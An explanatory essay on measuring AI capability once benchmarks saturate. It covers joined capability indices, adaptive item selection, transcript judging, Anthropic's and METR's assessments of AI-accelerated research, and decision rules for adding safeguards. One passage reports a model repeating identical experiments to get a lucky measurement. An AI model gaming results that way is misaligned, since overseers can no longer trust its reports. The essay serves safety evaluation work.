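The resulting capability estimates also predict METR time horizons, which were not used in the fit. Among models with both measures, capability explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62 percent for single benchmarks. A doubling of the time horizon corresponded to about 0.19 units of capability, and Epoch AI's ten best models were all within about 0.2 units of each other.

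Epoch AI now publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks (Epoch AI's *Overview*). It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon (Epoch AI's *FAQ*). The statistical method is now Bayesian, but it gives capability a wide, flat prior (Epoch AI's *Methodology*), so it causes little of the shrinkage that makes other Bayesian estimates too low for strong models.

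### The few benchmarks that place a top model

Joining benchmarks doesn't make the solved ones informative again. In the 2025 paper's least-squares fit, a benchmark's influence on a model's estimate depends on the square of αP(1 − P), where α is the benchmark's slope and P is the model's predicted score. If two benchmarks have the same slope, one on which the model scores 97 percent has about 1/74 as much influence as one on which it scores 50 percent. Thirty such benchmarks at 97 percent would together have less influence than one at 50 percent.

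Epoch AI's current rules reflect this by including a model in the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent, after an adjustment that puts benchmarks on a common range. A model that had solved every benchmark would have no index value, however many it had taken.

A benchmark with a shallow slope stays useful for longer. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. Under the formula, a model that improved from 165 to 175 would gain about 9 percentage points on WeirdML but only 1.4 on ARC-AGI. That improvement is large, roughly two doublings of the time horizon, but on ARC-AGI it would be easy to mistake for noise.

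At the other extreme, the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks is poorly known. Few models do well on a new benchmark at first, so most of the scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve. Epoch AI thinks this made its 2025 difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks somewhat too high. An evaluator who kept such an estimate fixed would overestimate the capability of the first model to score well on the benchmark. Refitting everything with the new model included reduces the error, but then that model's results determine both its own estimated capability and much of what the evaluator knows about the benchmark.

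Faulty items cause errors in the other direction. If 5 percent of the items on a benchmark are faulty, a perfect model scores 95 percent. With a slope of 1, the formula then places that model only 2.9 units above the benchmark's difficulty.

### Claude Mythos Preview on two joined scales

Anthropic built its own version of the index and first reported it in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes fitting it to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few models and evaluations link the internal results to the public ones, so values from the two indices aren't comparable.

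Anthropic wanted to know whether its models were improving faster than before. It took the models that had each set a new company record, split them into an early and a late period, fitted a straight line to each period, and divided the late slope by the early one. A ratio of 1 would mean the pace had not changed. With three different split points, the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

Even the lowest value suggests that progress had sped up, but all three values depend on the estimate for Mythos Preview, which was the least certain. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were below Mythos Preview's level and that too few were near it to measure the model precisely. Suppose that progress on a scale like Epoch AI's has been steady at 10 points a year, and that the late rate is calculated from two models released six months apart. If the second model's estimate is 5 points too high, the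 ratio is 2 even though progress hasn't sped up.

Anthropic's error bars may also be too narrow. They come from the spread of results when Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80 percent of the benchmarks. If no benchmark appears twice in a sample, any two samples share most of their benchmarks, so the results vary too little. For a simple average, the spread would be about half the true sampling error. Anthropic found that the ratio stayed relatively stable when it removed whole families of benchmarks, but it named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty.

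In Epoch AI's simulations, a joined scale reliably revealed a twofold speed-up within two to three months. This is encouraging, but simulated data depend on the researchers' assumptions. The result applies to a model like Mythos Preview only if those assumptions include a shortage of hard benchmarks.

The method has also helped measure a dangerous capability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a known software weakness. It used a modified version of the procedure in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, which takes the difficulties and slopes from the general index and refits only the models' capabilities. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners in April came out 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent interval: 3 to 13 months).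 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Some commentators had thought the two models were about equal, partly because some results were for an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, but also because many of the first benchmarks used for the comparison were nearly saturated. The gap became clear after other researchers released harder benchmarks such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The index made their results comparable with older ones, but the new information came from tasks that the models still failed.

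Epoch AI also had to choose the maximum achievable score for some benchmarks. It set the maximum for CyberGym at 95 percent because about 5 percent of the vulnerability descriptions were too vague, and it suspected that even this was too high. ExploitGym's creators estimated that only 60 to 70 percent of its vulnerabilities allowed the required attack, so Epoch AI set the maximum at 65 percent. Any maximum of 50 percent or more gave similar results.

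No such repair was possible for finding new vulnerabilities, as opposed to exploiting known ones, because no unsaturated public benchmark measured that skill in source code. Epoch AI instead counted the serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations, which were 142 percent above the 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, so the rise may reflect more searching rather than a more capable model. In curl, which is heavily audited, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI left open whether the model was better at finding vulnerabilities.

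### Choosing harder items

A benchmark can look solved while some of its items still separate strong models, because the easy items dominate the average score. Hofmann and colleagues developed Fluid Benchmarking, which concentrates on the items that are informative about the model being tested. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a two-parameter item response model to the results of 102 language models. After every answer from a new model, the program estimates the model's ability. It then picks the unused item with the highest Fisher information at that ability, so a model that keeps answering correctly gets harder items.

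Hofmann and colleagues tested whether the lost information can be recovered, using snapshots of six models during training. They reasoned that if a benchmark isn't saturated, later snapshots should score higher, and they measured this with the rank correlation between training time and estimated performance. With 50 random items, the correlation was 0.62 for ordinary accuracy and 0.69 for ability estimates. Selecting items adaptively raised the correlation for ability estimates to 0.86. For one model, OLMo2-7B, accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag items barely changed over the last 30 percent of training, while the adaptive ability estimate kept rising to the end.

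On MMLU, adaptive selection also picked fewer mislabelled items, averaging 0.01 per set, compared with 0.75 in a random set of 100.

With 500 items per benchmark, however, the three correlations were much closer, at 0.79, 0.85 and 0.88. The benchmark already contained the hard items, and a large enough sample includes them. Choosing items well lets an evaluator get the same precision from fewer items, but no selection can contain more information about ability than the full set. Similarly, in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera and colleagues needed only about ten adaptively chosen items to recover the full score for several safety benchmarks, which cut the cost by 97 to 99 percent. If the full score is near the ceiling, the score recovered from those ten items will be too.

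Fluid Benchmarking also has a ceiling. It assigns the same maximum difficulty to every item that none of the 102 models passed. A new model that is better than all 102 quickly reaches these items, and the program can't pick the right one to give it next. Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting regularly with newer models, but that works only once some of those models have passed some of the items, so the first model to reach them remains hard to place.

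### Reading how a model solved the tasks

If a model passes every item, the remaining evidence of its ability is in its transcripts, the full records of its reasoning, messages and use of software tools. Two models can reach the same correct answer in different ways. In October 2026, researchers from LASR Labs (an AI safety research programme), the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions tested whether these differences reveal ability. Their study, *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, simulated saturation with models whose ability on harder items was already known.

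The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release and used each group to predict the next. They called an item saturated if the three strongest older models all passed it. They took up to 100 saturated items in each subject and kept only the transcripts with correct answers, so the prediction couldn't use failures. They then compared the predicted ability with an item response estimate from the remaining, harder items. The main test covered 16 open-weight models with visible reasoning from late 2025 and early 2026.

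They compared four ways of using the transcripts:

- simple features, such as the length of the text and how often it contains words of doubt or self-correction;
- embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers that represents its content;
- absolute scoring, in which a language model reads one transcript and rates its writer's capability from 1 to 10;
- pairwise judging, in which a language model reads two correct transcripts for the same item and picks the one by the more capable model.

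Pairwise judging needs a way to turn preferences into an estimate of ability. The researchers first had the judge compare the older models with one another. If the judge prefers one model over another with log-odds ℓ, the assumed relationship is

ℓ = k(θ₁ − θ₂)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two models' known abilities and k measures how sensitive the judge is to a difference between them. Suppose the judge picks the stronger of two older models 75 percent of the time when they are 1 unit apart. The log-odds are 1.1, so k is 1.1. If the judge then prefers a new model over one of these older models 90 percent of the time, the log-odds are 2.2 and the new model should be 2 units better. The final estimate is a weighted average over many such comparisons, with a prior centred on the older models.

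In one example from the study, two models answered a physics question about the possible energies of a quantum system. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b recalled the standard result in a few lines, while the much stronger glm-5.2 also derived it. The judge preferred glm-5.2 whichever transcript came first, and gave the derivation as its reason. When the same judge scored the transcripts on an absolute scale, it gave both a 6. It missed a small mathematical error in glm-5.2's answer under both methods, so it was rewarding the presence of a derivation without checking it thoroughly.

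### How much the transcripts revealed

Pairwise judging had an average squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for the baseline. These correspond to typical errors of about 0.5 and 1.2 units of ability. The simple features had an average squared error of 0.86, and embeddings and absolute scoring each had 1.01. Pairwise judging was also the only one of the four methods that beat the baseline significantly when the researchers accounted for each method's confidence in its predictions.

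| Subject | Baseline error | Judging error | Judging error as share of baseline | Same share if every model passes every item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 | 33% | 118% |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 | 32% | 81% |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 | 7% | 19% |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 | 19% | 40% |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 | 19% | 49% |

The last column is the closest to a fully solved benchmark. In the main test, weaker models could still fail some of the saturated items, and those items were then left out of those models' comparisons. When the researchers kept only items that every older and newer model in the period had passed, judging still halved the error overall, but it was no better than the baseline in science. This stricter rule also moved items into the harder set, which changed the ability that the judge had to predict and may explain part of the decline.

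Coding and cybersecurity transcripts probably reveal more because they record a long series of decisions, whereas a science answer can be a few lines of text. Coding transcripts even predicted cybersecurity ability better than the baseline did, and vice versa.

The baseline is easy to beat, however, because it gives every new model the average ability of the older ones and so assumes no progress. In the study's overall ability estimates, the coding average rose by about 1.2 units from the first half of 2025 to the second. Adding the same rise again would have predicted the eight models of early 2026 with a squared error of about 0.14, compared with about 1.15 for the old average. Judging reduced the error for the same eight models from 1.64 to 0.11, on abilities measured with the harder items alone. So much of the gain in coding may come from recognising that new models are better than old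 ones, which an evaluator could guess from their release dates. A trend can't identify a model that is far ahead of it, though, which is when a safety evaluator most needs help.

The judge's accuracy also depends on which parts of the transcript it is shown. Hiding the models' reasoning raised the error from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding and from 0.20 to 0.75 in cybersecurity. The companies with the most capable models usually keep the reasoning private, so the researchers tested six closed models on coding with all reasoning hidden: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Judging beat the baseline on all six. They did not run this test in cybersecurity, where hiding either the reasoning or the tool use made predictions much worse.

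Judging every pair of models cost $55 to $105 for each half-year, far less than writing new tasks. But in mathematics for early 2026, the error grew as the judge read more items, probably because it had a consistent bias that extra comparisons reinforced.

### When a new kind of model arrives

The method failed badly for the study's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers predicted the mathematical ability of eight models from early 2025 by comparing them with models from late 2024, none of which was a reasoning model. The squared error was 0.24 for the three new models that weren't reasoning models and 6.20 for the five that were. The estimates for those five were 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. Over all eight, judging did slightly worse than the baseline.

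The judge, Llama 3.3, was an older, non-reasoning model, and the long reasoning in the transcripts may have confused it. That can't be the whole explanation, since removing the reasoning only reduced the error to 3.37.

A more basic explanation is that k was estimated from the wrong kind of model. Among the older models, those that wrote slightly better solutions to easy problems were also better at hard ones by a roughly predictable amount. Reasoning models improved greatly on hard problems, but easy problems leave little room to show that improvement. Suppose a new model is 3 units better than an older one, but the judge prefers its solutions to easy problems only 75 percent of the time. With k at 1.1, the estimate will put the new model 1 unit ahead, 2 units too low.

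The simple features did even worse, with an average squared error of 578 in mathematics. That is a typical error of 24 units, on a scale where the models in the study spanned about 6. The regression had learned how features such as length relate to ability in older models, and then had to extrapolate to transcripts unlike any those models had produced.

Greater ability alone didn't cause such failures. In the main test, the error of pairwise judging didn't grow as new models moved further above the strongest older one. But predictions got worse when the new models and the comparison models came from more distant periods. In science, the error for early-2026 models was 0.25 with comparison models from the previous half-year and 10.39 with models from 2023. The error grew by similar amounts when the researchers predicted backward to older, weaker models, which suggests that the judge has trouble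 with unfamiliar models rather than strong ones.

An evaluator with only a solved benchmark would see no sign of this error. The transcripts would all be correct, the judge would still produce preferences, and the formula would still return a number. The researchers found the error only because they also had the models' results on harder items.

### Whether joined scales could fail in the same way

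A joined scale also assumes that the relative difficulty of two benchmarks, estimated from past models tested on both, will be the same for the next model. If a new training method improves mathematics much more than anything else, mathematics benchmarks become easier relative to the rest, and no single number describes the new model well.

Epoch AI's 2025 data contain a mild form of this problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Rivera and colleagues needed three separate factors to explain most of the differences between models on safety benchmarks, although those benchmarks measure traits such as truthfulness and strictness in refusing requests more than they measure dangerous skills.

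The resulting error could raise or lower the estimate. Suppose a new model has a capability of 6 in mathematics and 4 in everything else. If three quarters of the benchmarks it hasn't solved are about mathematics, its estimate will be around 5.5, and if only a quarter are, around 4.5. Researchers tend to write hard benchmarks in subjects where answers are easy to check, and easy checking also makes those subjects the easiest for AI developers to train on. Joined scales may therefore overestimate general capability at the top, whereas the transcript judges underestimated reasoning models. An advantage of joined scales is that the evaluator can detect a poor fit by comparing a model's actual scores on unsolved benchmarks with the predicted ones, as Epoch AI did.

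Item response theory may also be unreliable for AI evaluation. It comes from examinations taken by thousands of people, whose abilities are spread fairly smoothly. AI evaluators have far fewer models, many of them closely related, and often far more items. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated this situation under 18,000 conditions, using item parameters and ability patterns from six widely used benchmarks. Classical fitting methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. Faster methods could handle the size, but they gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when the models' abilities weren't normally distributed.

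More reassuringly, *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimated item difficulties from just 12 models and got nearly the same values after leaving out any one model and refitting. But any two of those fits share at least ten models, so they should agree closely unless one model strongly affects the estimates. The test also can't show what would happen with a thirteenth model of a new kind, because all the fits would be wrong about it in the same way.

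The criticism by Jiang and colleagues applies least to Epoch AI's scale, which has several times as many models as benchmarks. It applies more to methods that estimate the difficulty of every item, including the one that produced the true abilities in the transcript study. For coding, that method used about two dozen models and more than 250 tasks. Even on Epoch AI's scale, only the few models that score well above zero on the hardest benchmarks help determine those benchmarks' difficulty and slope, and many of these models come from the same few companies.

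## The view that a solved test can no longer support a claim of safety

Some argue that once a model has solved a test, evaluators should stop using that test to estimate its ability and say that they cannot rule out the dangerous capability. Evaluators who instead correct the estimate up or down, or look for extra evidence, still end up with an estimate.

On this view, a developer that wants to show that a model is below a capability threshold needs an upper limit on the model's ability, and a near-perfect score doesn't provide one. Publishing a single figure, such as METR's 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, can make it look as if the test had set a limit.

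### The cost of harder tests

The obvious remedy is a harder test, but harder tests cost more. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, cost about $100,000, which shocked many academics in 2024. Fifty tasks that each take a month of full-time work (about 160 hours) would cost more than $5 million at the hourly rate used in the $1 million estimate for extending METR's suite.

Harder tests also take longer to build. Someone has to design and check a month-long task, and then a person needs a month to attempt it. Models keep improving in the meantime and may be able to solve the test before it is finished. Supporters of this view predicted in early 2026 that by mid-2027, if progress continued at the same rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier would be able to rule out dangerous capabilities.

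More money would not solve the whole problem, because evaluators who search for an upper limit assume that the model is below the threshold. If it is above, an accurate measurement will not be reassuring, however hard the test is.

### Safeguards without proof of danger

Developers had already accepted part of this argument in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against helping people make weapons, including biological ones. It had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. In July, OpenAI similarly applied the safeguards for its "High" level of biological capability to ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

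Anthropic reasoned the same way about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company found it hard to be confident whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It applied its safeguards anyway, including classifiers that check requests and answers in real time. Under its current policy, Anthropic may examine a threshold in less detail if its safeguards are already in place, because whether a model has reached the threshold then matters less to the overall risk.

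Precautions were relatively easy to take in these cases, since the classifiers already existed and covered a narrow range of topics. They were harder to take for Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses that threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, for instance by doubling the pace. Here Anthropic looked for other evidence that the model had not crossed the threshold, rather than assuming from a solved test that it had.

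### Staff surveys in place of solved tests

Anthropic used to rely on a suite of automated research tasks. A model that failed them probably lacked skills it would need to speed up research, so failure helped to show that the model had not reached the threshold. Claude Mythos Preview did too well on the tasks for the suite to serve this purpose. On one task it made a piece of code run 399 times faster, and Anthropic considers a 300-fold speed-up equivalent to 40 hours of human work. Anthropic concluded that the suite "no longer provides evidence" that the model's capabilities fall short of the threshold.

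Anthropic stopped reporting the tasks with a maximum score, which no longer separated recent models, and kept reporting those without one because they still showed that the new model was better than older ones. Even a score with no maximum doesn't set an upper limit on a model's capability, however. A 399-fold speed-up shows progress over a 190-fold one, but nobody knows what speed-up a model capable of automating AI research would achieve.

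Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had already been too easy for Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

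METR objected to several features of this survey:

- The lowest answer available was "<50% chance", which covers everything from near impossibility to almost even odds.
- The survey's title and introduction told employees that Anthropic would use it to decide whether to rule out the threshold. A table asked about capabilities that "we don't expect to see".
- Five people at first gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, but not the people who had given reassuring ones.
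- METR doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their own work accurately, because of its experience with controlled trials of programmers.

After the follow-up, 15 people had chosen the lowest answer and one had never answered the question directly. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as negative.

METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied mainly on other evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. The lack of such reports is good evidence about a model that is already public, but a developer deciding whether to release a new model doesn't have that evidence yet.

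Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of being able to do so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic expected that a follow-up conversation would lower these numbers but did not hold one. It placed the model below the threshold mainly on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who relied on talking with employees and observing their work. The published examples of the model's weaknesses include a session in which it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement.

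Such examples are evidence of a weakness that a test with automatic marking could easily miss. But Anthropic chose them because they showed the model's limits, so they can't show how often the model works well. Anthropic later gave a similar reason for placing Claude Opus 5 below the threshold, saying that the model was not close to replacing the company's research staff.

### The pace of progress as a substitute

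Anthropic's other substitute was the trend in its capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. If capabilities are not improving faster than before, AI is probably not speeding up research much, so a steady trend could help rule out the threshold. But the index showed faster progress for Claude Mythos Preview, so the trend could no longer help rule it out.

Anthropic then had to show that AI had not caused the acceleration. It interviewed the people responsible for the main advances, who said they had not had much help from AI. It also followed up several early claims that the new model had made major research contributions, and found that the contributions were smaller than first thought. The public can't check the interviews because Anthropic kept the details of the advances secret, although it gave external reviewers more information.

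Anthropic also estimated how much the model could be speeding up progress. Its technical staff said that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive on average. Anthropic calculated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, because research also depends on computing power. Suppose progress rises as a fixed power e of researchers' output. Then

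40^e = 2, so e ≈ 0.19

and a fourfold gain in productivity speeds up progress by a factor of 4^0.19, or about 1.3.

By October, employees using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. The same formula converts this to a speed-up of about 1.6. However, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the October polls very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't carry over fully to the whole company.

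METR published its own estimate that November, after an 11-week investigation. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. Eighty percent of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.7 times.

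The trend also has biases. Infobae reports METR's warnings that the index may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the earlier rate was 10 percent below normal, an estimate of 1.9 should be about 1.7. The estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 shortly before METR's, which was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released.

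An outside investigation can correct some of these problems, but the public may not be able to check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation.

### A threshold that Anthropic could not rule out

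The substitutes stopped supporting a confident negative conclusion within seven months of the Claude Mythos Preview assessment. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that using the model internally did not double its research progress. The newsletter writer thezvi objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic had estimated the overall pace at 1.88 times the earlier rate, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When Anthropic refitted its index 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher.

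The objection is right that these results can't rule out a doubling of the overall pace, but the threshold concerns acceleration caused by AI. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra progress, the overall pace has to reach 2.25 times the earlier rate before AI alone has doubled it. That is close to the top of the interval, so well under 32 of the refits would reach it. The case for a crossing would be much stronger if AI's share were nearer 100 percent, and METR is very uncertain about that share.

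Anthropic's policy also covers acceleration the company expects. The day after the release, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the threshold on this basis, because of its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. It also warned that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it occurred.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the earlier models Anthropic had in July. It agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. After reading METR's investigation, Cotra thought the threshold for dramatic acceleration had apparently been crossed (quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

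The delay supports the view that a solved test should have shifted the burden of proof earlier. But METR's conclusion shows that a developer can have good reasons to think the risk is low even when it can no longer argue convincingly that a model is below an early-warning threshold, because such thresholds are meant to be crossed before the model becomes dangerous.

### When to add safeguards

A developer has to decide whether to add safeguards even if it can't say how capable the model is. Let p be the probability that the model is above the threshold, M the cost of missing a dangerous model and N the cost of needless safeguards. The developer should add safeguards if

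pM > (1 − p)N

The left side is the expected cost of leaving them out, and the right side is the expected cost of adding them. Rearranging gives

p > 1/(1 + M/N)

Suppose missing a dangerous model is 20 times as harmful as adding needless safeguards. The developer should then add safeguards if p, the probability that the model is dangerous, is above 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. With N, the harm from needless safeguards, set to 1, a p of 1 percent gives an expected harm of 0.2 without safeguards and 0.99 with them, so they are not justified. If p is 40 percent, the figures are 8 and 0.6, so safeguards are clearly justified.

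Both probabilities fit "<50% chance", the lowest answer in the survey about Claude Opus 4.6. Even if all 16 employees had chosen that answer and been right, it would have justified leaving out the safeguards only if missing a dangerous model were no worse than adding needless safeguards. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance". A well-founded answer of that kind would justify leaving out the safeguards even if a miss were 99 times as bad as adding them needlessly.

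Of the 18 people surveyed about Claude Mythos Preview, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level employee and four gave it an even chance. Counting these answers as 100 and 50 percent, and the other 13 as zero, gives a rough average of 17 percent, more than three times the 4.8 percent cutoff. This average overstates the case for acting, however, because replacing an entry-level employee is much easier than replacing the whole research staff.

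Applying the rule still takes judgment. As the 40-item example showed, p after a perfect score depends heavily on the prior, and people will also disagree about M and N. But the developer often doesn't need a precise p. If the cutoff is 4.8 percent and reasonable assumptions give probabilities from 10 to 60 percent, every value in that range leads to the same decision. More measurement helps mainly when the plausible range includes the cutoff.

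### Precaution that any easy test could trigger

Critics of this view point out that an easy enough test will fail to rule out dangerous capabilities in almost any model. Every recent model can pass a primary-school arithmetic test, for example, and passing doesn't rule out the ability to design a weapon. If a solved test were enough to require safeguards, a developer would need them for every model, and a rival or regulator could trigger the requirement by choosing a trivial test.

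The decision rule shows what is wrong with that policy. Suppose p is 2 percent before the test, and every model above the threshold would pass. If the test is so easy that 98 percent of the models below the threshold would also pass, a pass raises p only to 2.04 percent. If the test is harder and only 20 percent of them would pass, a pass multiplies the odds by five and raises p to 9.3 percent. With a cutoff of 4.8 percent, the developer should add safeguards if the model passes the harder test but not if it passes the easy one. Requiring safeguards whenever p is above zero amounts to treating a missed danger as infinitely bad.

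Supporters can accept this without giving up their main claim. The developers made their decisions in 2025 because they no longer had the evidence they had relied on to show that their models lacked a dangerous capability, not because the models had passed an arbitrary test. A developer in this position has to rely on whatever else it knows. If its last model was already close to the threshold and the new one is clearly better, p may be above the cutoff before anyone runs the test.

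### Solved tests and real harm

A model can also solve a test without being able to cause the harm that the test stands for. On a set of virology questions that include images, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57 percent, while experts averaged 22 percent. It also passed Anthropic's thresholds for notable performance on two longer virology tasks. But when Anthropic had biologists without weapons experience use the model to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, their protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures out of a possible 18. Any one of these would have made the procedure fail, and Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. Even with a perfect protocol, someone would still have to do the difficult laboratory work.

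Tests of persuasion and hacking have the same weakness. In an evaluation of automated influence campaigns, a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without its usual safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic noted that the evaluation appeared saturated and measured performance in a simulated setting. Claude Mythos 5.2 nearly solved ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, but completed only 341 of the 869 tasks in ExploitGym, some of which are impossible. Anthropic placed it below its second cyber threshold, which requires a model to carry out whole operations by itself and keep adapting to the target's defences.

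These examples weaken the claim that evaluators can no longer set upper limits on capability. People in a trial can still score well below the maximum after a model has solved every set of questions on the subject. Such trials are slower and more expensive than question sets, and the protocol trial had only 12 participants using Claude Mythos Preview, so its results are imprecise. But failures in these trials are much more directly related to the harm the developer wants to prevent.

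A trial can help rule out a capability only if the evaluator decides in advance which result would count against the model. In a later biology trial with Claude Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again concluded that the model was below its higher biological threshold. thezvi agreed with the conclusion but asked what result would have changed it.

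## Which way the error runs

Settling whether estimates near the ceiling are too high or too low also requires evidence that could count against one side. Such evidence is hard to get for METR's time horizons, because an unexpected failure on an easy task can move the estimate either way. The failure shortens the 50 percent horizon if the slope of the fitted curve is fixed, but it can lengthen the horizon if the slope is free to vary.

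### One extra failure

Suppose an AI attempts 60 tasks, ten at each of six lengths. Each length is four times the one before, from about 1 minute up to 16 hours. The AI passes every task of up to 1 hour, 9 of the 10 tasks at 4 hours and 6 of the 10 at 16 hours. Fitting METR's curve, P = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), to these results gives a slope β of 1.54 and a horizon h of 20.1 hours.

The table shows how the horizon changes when one pass becomes a failure. The middle column keeps the slope at 1.54, and the right-hand column refits it.

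| Extra failure | Horizon, slope fixed | Horizon, slope free |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1 h | 20.1 h |
| On a 16-hour task | 16.6 h | 15.7 h |
| On a 4-hour task | 16.6 h | 19.5 h |
| On a 1-hour task | 16.6 h | 26 h |
| On a 1-minute task | 16.6 h | 100 h |

With a fixed slope, the estimate depends only on the total number of passes, so each failure lowers the estimate by 3.5 hours, whichever task it is on. With a free slope, a failure on a 1-minute task makes the horizon five times as long, because fitting that failure lowers the slope to 0.52. The AI still passed most of the longest tasks, so the curve is above 50 percent at 16 hours, and with a shallower slope it falls to 50 percent at a much longer task length.

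A rough formula shows when the effect reverses. Let x be the logarithm of a task's length. Let m and V be the mean and variance of x over the suite, counting each task in proportion to P(1 − P), so that tasks with uncertain outcomes count most. To a first approximation, a failure at x lengthens the horizon if

(ln h − m)(m − x) > V

For an AI in the middle of the suite, m is close to ln h, so the left side is close to zero and hardly any failure can lengthen the horizon. Near the ceiling, few tasks are longer than the horizon, so m falls below ln h. In the example, m corresponds to 10.7 hours, while the horizon is 20.1 hours. Failures on tasks shorter than roughly 4 hours then lengthen the horizon.

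Adding longer tasks to the suite removes most of the problem. If it also had ten 64-hour tasks and the AI failed nine of them, the AI's horizon would be 18.7 hours without the 1-minute failure and 19.3 hours with it.

METR's real suite has many more short tasks than the example, so one slip matters less, but it still shifts the estimate in the same direction. When METR (2026) counted every result on tasks under 15 minutes as a pass, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9. Careless slips therefore inflate the estimate when the slope is free. With a fixed slope, a slip on a trivial task can lower a strong AI's horizon by several hours, which is too much.

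### The January 2026 retest

If estimates near the ceiling were systematically too high, adding longer tasks should bring them down. METR ran a version of this test in January 2026, when it more than doubled the number of tasks of 8 hours or more in its suite. It published old and new estimates, in minutes, for these models:

| Model | Change | Old suite (95% interval) | New suite (95% interval) |
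|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +11% | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |
| GPT-5 | +55% | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| o3 | +29% | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | +18% | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +7% | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| GPT-4, version 1106 | −57% | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| GPT-4, version 0314 | −35% | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |

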